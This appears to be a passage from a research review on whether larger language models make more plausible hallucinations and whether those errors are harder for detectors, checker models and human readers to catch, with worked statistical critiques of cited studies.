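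Models invent names unprompted. Dasu and colleagues cite Spracklen and colleagues' study of 576,000 code samples, in which models often repeated the package names they had made up. These errors are useful to an attacker because they are both plausible and repeated.

In Dasu and colleagues' test, whether a request looked ordinary seemed to matter most. Models accepted 94 percent of correctly spelled but fictional npm packages and only 14 percent of misspelled real ones. Wording also seemed to matter. Models hallucinated on 64 percent of requests presented as internal documentation and 43 percent of those from someone learning a language, but each request was worded only one way, so the two groups may also have differed in what they asked. Differences between requests explained 34 percent of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models only 15 percent. Thirty-three of the 270 requests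 misled at least 16 of the 17 models.

These results show what is plausible to a model, but nobody asked programmers which of the invented packages they would have believed were real. A name like *dotenv-vault-lite* would probably mislead people too. However, the two kinds of request are not always clearly distinct, because the theoretical group included algorithms with invented names, which a reader might also have to look up. One of them, the "Hirsch-Tanaka succinct suffix DAG", misled every model.

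### Common facts that displace rare ones

The idea that larger models might be more prone to some plausible errors goes back at least to TruthfulQA, a test of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *When the Wrong Key Wins* that the test showed models can reproduce common human falsehoods. Lin and colleagues, who created it, also reported that the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. That trend did not last. For example, after further training with human feedback, OpenAI's GPT-4 did much better on the test than GPT-3.5, so the early result is best treated as a finding about the models of its time.

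The stronger evidence that some errors increase with size comes from the experiments by Zhang and colleagues on knowledge overshadowing, the error a model makes when it completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". Their relative hallucination rate *R*, the frequency of the common answer on the rare prompt divided by its frequency on the common one, followed a simple law as models grew:

*R* = *γ* × log(*S* / *S*₀)

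Here *S* is the number of parameters, and *γ* and *S*₀ are constants fitted to the data. Every tenfold increase in *S* adds the same amount to *R*. The law can't hold indefinitely, because *R* would eventually pass 1, which would mean that the model gave the common answer more often to the wrong prompt than to the right one.

*R* also rose when the common statements outnumbered the rare ones by more, and when the two kinds of prompt shared more words. Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for these two effects, but not for the effect of model size. They suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently and so merge rare facts into common patterns. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it separately.

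#### Whether the model knew the right answer

Some of these errors seem to occur even when the model has stored the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues' method of generating text finds words that a model gives too little weight, such as "Groundhog", and increases their weight. On one test, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 22 to 50 percent. The method adds no facts to the model, so the model must have already stored at least some of the answers that the common ones displaced.

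Tong and colleagues found similar competition in models choosing between two answers. One question described a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with a group called the All-Stars, and asked whether it was Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The model chose Clapton, even though he had been associated with the All-Stars. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model associated Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart, and that this outweighed the condition that ruled Clapton out.

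To test whether frequency causes such preferences, they trained three models further on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people, varying how often a fact appeared with one person and not the other. The more unequal the exposure, the more strongly each model later favoured the person it had seen with that fact. This is good evidence that repeated association can bias an answer, and the researchers could control exposure as they could not with children. However, the three models came from different families, so the experiment cannot show whether size affects this bias.

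Strong associations don't always lead to errors. In another experiment by Tong and colleagues, which used questions about scientists, removing an informative keyword changed the models' preferences about as much after correct answers as after wrong ones. A model errs when a misleading association outweighs the evidence for the right answer. This resembles the balance between gist and verbatim memory in people.

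#### Whether displaced answers are plausible

Some of the wrong answers in Zhang and colleagues' examples would mislead many readers. When asked who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, whose own paper on scaling laws is better known. Other wrong answers would mislead almost nobody, such as GPT-4o's claim that a dead cat had a 50 percent chance of being alive. GPT-4o made this error in a version of Schrödinger's puzzle with a longer description of the box, but correctly answered zero in a short version.

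The experiments that varied model size can't show whether the remaining errors are plausible, because Zhang and colleagues trained the models on random strings of tokens, so there was no general knowledge for a wrong answer to fit. They then checked the law on invented facts in ordinary English. In one set, several unrelated events all had "Dubai" as their location, and one other event had "Istanbul". A model that answers "Dubai" for every event has learned a common pattern, but a reader has no particular reason to believe that a toy company's move from Paris to London took place in Dubai.

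#### Whether the rate of errors rises

If larger models recall common facts at least as well as smaller ones, the rise in *R* is also a rise in the rate of this particular error. It is not necessarily a rise in the total number of errors, because *R* ignores every other wrong answer. A small model that completes "Happy Groundhog" with "table" is wrong, but the measure doesn't count it. Suppose that two models each receive 100 rare prompts and give these invented results:

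| Response to a rare prompt | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 20 | 30 |
| The common answer | 30 | 55 |
| Some other wrong answer | 50 | 15 |
| *All wrong answers* | *80* | *70* |

If the small model gives the common answer to 75 percent of the common prompts and the large model gives it to all of them, *R* rises from 0.40 to 0.55. The large model also makes nearly twice as many errors of this kind but is wrong less often overall. Dewhurst and colleagues found a similar pattern in recognition, where older children accepted more unlisted words that were related to the list but fewer that were unrelated.

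Zhang and colleagues' results therefore suggest that one kind of associative error becomes more common. In ordinary use, however, few questions may set a rare fact against a common one. If only 5 in 100 do, the same increase, from 30 to 55 percent, adds just over one error per 100 questions. A larger model could make up for that by answering two more of the other 95 correctly.

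## Whether the errors of larger models are harder to detect

The claim that errors become harder to detect as models grow comes from an experiment with programs trained on labelled examples. Such a program, a measure of the model's own uncertainty and a human reader may give different results for the same false answer, and model size may affect each of them differently.

### The experiment behind the claim

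In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Jiri Hron, Laura Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind controlled which facts their models learned by training them only on entries from Google's Knowledge Graph. Each entry in this database has a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has the track" and a song title. The models ranged from 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model a subject and a relation and let it fill in the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched no object listed for that subject and relation.

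Larger and longer-trained models hallucinated less when the set of facts stayed the same. Each fact appeared only once in each pass through the data, so a model needed 20 or more passes to get close to its lowest error rate. Even the largest model, trained longest on 1 percent of the database, got about 5 percent of those facts wrong. Making its choice of words less random lowered the error rate to 1.5 percent, but the model then produced fewer of the correct answers to questions that had several, such as who wrote a paper.

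Hron and colleagues built each model's detectors from the model itself. In the simpler version they trained only a new final layer, and in the more powerful one they adjusted all the parameters. Some detectors judged a completed entry. Others were designed to identify the first wrong token from the model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. All the test questions came from the model's training data, so every hallucination was a failure to reproduce a fact the model had been trained on.

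The detectors were more accurate on the answers of larger models, but Hron and colleagues point out that accuracy is misleading here. If a model gets 5 percent of its answers wrong, a detector that never flags anything is right 95 percent of the time. They relied instead on precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. A detector that flags more answers usually gains recall and loses precision. The precision-recall curve plots this trade-off, and the area under it summarizes how well the detector works, with 1 as a perfect score.

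The area was smallest for the largest and longest-trained models, which hallucinated least. Their detectors were also the largest, which should have helped, since larger detectors did better when judging the same model's answers. Hron and colleagues concluded that the remaining hallucinations become harder to detect as models grow.

### Why rarer errors lower the score

That conclusion doesn't follow from the measure, because the area under the precision-recall curve also falls when errors become rarer. If *h* is the share of answers that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong answers that a detector flags, and *f* the share of true answers that it flags by mistake, then:

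precision = (*r* × *h*) / (*r* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*))

Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of true answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from each of two models.

| | Half the answers wrong | 5% of the answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
| True answers flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Precision | 89% | 30% |
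| Wrong answers missed | 100 | 10 |

The detector distinguishes wrong answers from true ones equally well for both models, but its precision falls from 89 percent on the first to 30 percent on the second because the second gives far more true answers that it can flag by mistake. Even a much better detector, which catches 90 percent of errors and wrongly flags only 5 percent of true answers, has a precision of 49 percent on the second model, well below the weaker detector's 89 percent on the first. A detector that flags answers at random has a precision equal to the share of wrong answers, so the area under its precision-recall curve is about 0.50 for the first model and 0.05 for the second.

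Hron and colleagues acknowledge that the differing error rates strongly affected their detectors' results and that they did not try to adjust for this. Their findings therefore don't show whether errors became harder to detect, became easier or stayed the same. Low precision is still a problem for users, who may stop checking alarms that are usually false. But fewer errors get past the detector when a model makes fewer of them.

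Researchers can separate how hard errors are to detect from how rare they are by reporting *r* and *f* separately, since each is a share of only one kind of answer. They can also test a detector on equal numbers of true and wrong answers, or report its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, whatever the error rate.

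AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve can move in opposite directions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports both for a detector that uses the uncertainty of Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters. The model got 36 percent of trivia questions and 78 percent of medical questions wrong. The area under the precision-recall curve was higher for the medical questions (0.87 against 0.77), which would suggest that the medical errors were easier to detect, but AUROC was much lower (0.69 against 0.88). Because 78 percent of the medical answers were wrong, flagging answers at random would already have given an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.78, so the detector added little.

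AUROC is still unreliable when there are few correct answers or few errors. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), two small models each answered only 5 to 12 of 200 trivia questions correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval for one detector's AUROC on one of these models ran from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.86, which is good. The same problem arises when a large model makes few errors. If it gets 5 percent of 200 questions wrong, that leaves only ten errors for testing a detector.

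### Language models as checkers

A later experiment avoided the problem of rare errors and still found that stronger models' errors were harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 4,444 problems in mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model also checked answers from all 15 without seeing the correct solution. The researchers selected eight answers per model and problem, four right and four wrong where possible, and calculated separately how often the models accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

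Checkers rejected a substantially smaller share of the wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. They also accepted right answers from stronger models slightly more often, so they may have been somewhat more willing to accept any answer from these models. Problem difficulty is unlikely to explain the result. Stronger models tend to fail on harder problems, but the share of wrong answers that checkers rejected showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

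This is the best evidence for the claim, although the experiment ranked models by the share of problems they solved, not by size. Larger models in a family usually solve more, but a recent small model can be stronger than an older large one. The problems also required a lot of reasoning, and a subtle flaw in a long argument is a different kind of error from a factual error such as a wrong birthplace.

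Checkers may miss these errors partly because they make the same ones. A checker that would have given the same wrong answer has little reason to reject it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) compared only models from different developers and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Checking therefore helps weaker models more. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma 2 models, the accuracy gap between the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions shrank by 76 percent. The smaller model had more errors to remove, and GPT-4o presumably caught a larger share of them.

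Models that were better at solving problems were generally also better at checking answers, so a stronger checker can make up for some of the difficulty of detecting larger models' errors. But when the answers came from strong models, using GPT-4o as the checker sometimes improved the results no more than using the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither improved them much.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) is more encouraging. Three models solved advanced mathematics problems and then checked each step of their own solutions. The share of their verdicts that matched those of human annotators was higher than the share of their steps that were correct. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have caught some of their own mistakes. However, this result compares solving with checking, not small models with large ones.

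### Disagreement among a model's answers

A detector can also use the model's own uncertainty. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers disagree in meaning when someone asks the same question several times. A program groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × log(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model answers the question about Halvik's exports ten times. If all ten answers are "dried cod", semantic entropy is 0. If five are "dried cod" and five are "herring", it is 0.69, and if all ten name different products, it is 2.30. Higher values suggest that the model is guessing. The method can't detect a repeated error, such as ten answers of "dried cod".

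In a preprint, Chakrabarti used semantic entropy to test whether larger models' false claims look less uncertain. Qwen3 models wrote long answers to open-ended prompts, and another language model searched the web to label each factual claim as supported or unsupported. For each unsupported claim, a program then sorted 25 of the same model's answers to the same prompt by whether they implied the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The entropy across these three groups can be at most 1.10.

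| Model size | First false claim in an answer | False claims directly after another |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 |

Semantic entropy on first false claims fell by 30 percent from the smallest model to the largest, though not with every increase in size. At every size, it was lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for first ones. Once a model has written something false, what comes next may follow naturally from it, so the model's other signs of uncertainty fade too.

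However, these averages cover only false claims, and a detector has to distinguish false claims from true ones. Larger models are probably more consistent about true claims as well. If semantic entropy fell just as much for true claims, a detector with a lower threshold could work as well as before. With the old threshold, it would miss more errors, which is a good reason to recalibrate detectors for each model.

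Low entropy also has two possible meanings in this version of the method. The entropy is 0 when all 25 answers fall into one group, which happens both when they all imply the false claim and when none of them mentions it. Some of the claims with low scores may therefore be details that the model wrote only once, and counting how many answers supported each claim would identify them.

By another measure in the same preprint, however, false claims were no harder to detect in the larger models. Chakrabarti compared the probability that each of four models gave to its own words with the probability that a larger model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, gave to them. A statistical procedure then identified stretches where the model that wrote them was much more confident than the Qwen3 model. False claims fell in these stretches about 1.7 times as often as true ones. As a detector, this comparison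 had an AUROC of 0.68 for the smallest of the four models and 0.71 for the other three. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. The method needs a stronger model for comparison, so it cannot be used on the strongest model available.

Outside information can make an even greater difference. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested detectors on questions about scientists that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got wrong even though it could usually answer questions about the individual facts. Semantic entropy was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.53, and detectors that used the model's activations scored between 0.57 and 0.66. A checker that could read the scientists' full profiles scored up to 0.99 on the same errors.

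### Errors that build up in long answers

Chakrabarti's main claim is that larger models are less reliable because false claims become more common towards the end of their answers. The preprint measures the relative increase in the frequency of false claims from the beginning of an answer to its end. The table shows results for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models on three sets of prompts. The final column is calculated from the two before it.

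| Prompts | Model size | False claims at the start | Relative increase | False claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.6 billion | 97.0% | 1.6% | 99% |
| Biographies | 32 billion | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45% |
| Open-ended topics | 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| Open-ended topics | 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |
| Subjects from real chatbot conversations | 0.6 billion | 89.0% | 3.3% | 92% |
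| Subjects from real chatbot conversations | 32 billion | 45.0% | 89.7% | 85% |

In biographies, the large model's error rate more than triples from the start to the end of an answer, but still ends at less than half the small model's rate. Comparing relative increases makes the small model look more stable, because 97 percent of its claims are false at the start and its error rate could rise by only about 3 percent even if every later claim were false.

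The large model's error rate also rises by more percentage points over the course of a long answer. For subjects from real conversations, it starts far below the small model's rate and ends only slightly below it. A reader who checks the first few claims and finds them true may trust the rest too much. This risk is greater with the large model because the accuracy of its early claims is a poorer guide to the accuracy of its later ones.

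The increase did not grow steadily with model size. On subjects from real conversations, it was 75 percent at 8 billion parameters, 31 percent at 14 billion and 90 percent at 32 billion. In biographies written by OLMo models, it was smaller at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion, though the figure for the larger model was very uncertain.

A similar difference between relative and absolute rates appears in consecutive claims. In answers that contained both true and false claims, the 0.6-billion-parameter model made a false claim 80 percent of the time after another false claim and 74 percent of the time after a true one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50 and 29 percent. The ratio of the two rates rose from 1.08 to 1.71, although both rates fell. Someone who finds a false claim in the larger model's answer therefore has a better clue that the next one may be false.

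### Confidence, activations and follow-up questions

Some detectors work better on larger models. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of detecting wrong answers, using seven models' answers to 500 trivia questions. One uses the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the words in its answer. The other uses a probe, a simple program that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones from the model's activations. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

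| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | Probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

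Confidence became a better guide to errors as models grew. The four Pythia models were trained on the same text, so they make the fairest comparison, and their scores rose with each increase in size, from 0.575 to 0.761. A model that can answer very few questions may be no more confident when it happens to be right than when it is wrong. The smallest Pythia model gave only about 48 correct answers, so its score is imprecise, but under the original claim, scores should have fallen as models grew.

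The probe results are less clear. Roy and colleagues' figures don't show a boundary at 400 million parameters, although they conclude that models below that size have no reliable internal signal of hallucination and that some larger ones do. The probe scored 0.677 on the smallest model and 0.671 on Qwen2.5, which is 60 times as large. Within the Pythia family, its score rose up to 1.4 billion parameters and then fell.

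Unlike a confidence score, a probe can detect likely errors before the model writes its first word. At that point, the probe scored 0.619 on GPT-2 Small and 0.630 on Qwen2.5, so size again made little difference. Shifting the models' activations along the direction the probe had found did not correct any wrong answers in any of the seven models.

Other probes have scored much higher than the 0.671 that Roy and colleagues report. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports scores between 0.94 and 0.96 on three test datasets for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and similar scores for Llama and Mistral models of about the same size. This gap is far larger than any difference Roy and colleagues found between small and large models. Differences in the questions or the probe's design can therefore easily hide an effect of model size, or be mistaken for one.

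*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector that questions the model about its answer. In the paper's example, a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. The detector picks out the important facts and turns each into a question, such as when Argentina won. This time the model replies 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the detector flags the years. If the replies match the original answer, the detector checks whether the model was confident in them.

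They tried the method on three sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3, using three sets of questions. Each cell gives the area under the precision-recall curve, followed by the share of answers that were hallucinations.

| Model size | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 0.69 (65%) | 0.74 (69%) | 0.63 (49%) |
| 7 billion | 0.73 (58%) | 0.74 (60%) | 0.62 (46%) |
| 13 billion | 0.71 (54%) | 0.76 (64%) | 0.65 (50%) |

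Gupta and colleagues describe detection as similar across the three sizes, but after adjusting for error rates, it looks slightly better for the larger models. On Natural Questions, random flagging would score about 0.65 for the smallest model and 0.54 for the largest, and the detector's advantage over chance grew from 0.04 to 0.17. The advantage also grew on HotpotQA, from 0.05 to 0.12, and hardly changed on WebQA. As in the experiment by Hron and colleagues, the detector relied on the model it was judging, so a larger model also meant a more capable detector. The largest model was only about three and a half times the size of the smallest, so these results can't rule out a change over a wider range of sizes.

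### Human readers

People usually don't see a model's probabilities or activations, so they judge an answer by their own knowledge, what they can look up and how it reads. If they rely on general knowledge, they should catch a smaller proportion of errors as the share of plausible ones rises, even if no individual error becomes harder to spot.

The two invented models from the beginning answered 100 questions each. The small one gave 40 wrong answers, 10 of them plausible, and the large one gave 16, 8 of them plausible. Suppose a reader catches 80 percent of the implausible errors and 20 percent of the plausible ones. The reader then catches 26 of the small model's 40 errors (65 percent) and 8 of the large model's 16 (50 percent). By that measure, the large model's errors are harder to detect. But the reader misses 14 errors by the small model and only 8 by the large one, so the large model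 misleads the reader less often.

Recent experiments show that people miss many errors, including errors in their own field. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the wrong ratings and 10 percent of the correct ones. They caught 29 percent of the ratings that were wrong by two points, 41 percent of those wrong by three, and 55 percent of those wrong by four. Errors closer to the truth were harder to spot, as we would expect of plausible errors.

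Human readers' objections are also less reliable when errors are rare. At the experts' rates, 81 percent of their objections would be justified if half the ratings were wrong, but only 19 percent if one in twenty were. Most objections to a very accurate system's output would therefore be mistaken, and reviewers might reasonably become less inclined to object.

The researchers planted these errors, so the experiment does not show whether stronger models produce the less noticeable kind. Other studies examined statements that models wrote. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked people about a model's explanations of an AI agent's behavior. People's judgments of whether an explanation contained a hallucination had no significant relationship with whether it did, and the paper concludes that they could not detect hallucinations.

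That conclusion is too strong for the data. The estimated odds that people perceived a hallucination were 1.6 times higher when there was one than when there was none, but the published standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.26 to 10. The result is compatible with both no ability to detect hallucinations and a considerable ability to do so.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) helps explain why readers miss errors. People who evaluated the models' answers often skimmed them or looked for keywords. They tended to trust fluent, well-organized answers, and sometimes filled gaps or resolved contradictions themselves instead of reporting them. If larger models write more fluently, this trust could make their errors harder to notice, regardless of their content. However, the study does not measure how many errors people miss at different model sizes.

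None of these studies compares how well readers detect errors from small and large models, and neither does the 2024 experiment by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, which compared easy and hard questions. A direct test would mix true and false answers from a small and a large model, hide which model wrote each one, and record how many errors readers caught and how many true answers they doubted. Some readers should be allowed to look things up, and all should see any warnings the models gave with their answers, since either could help them catch an error.
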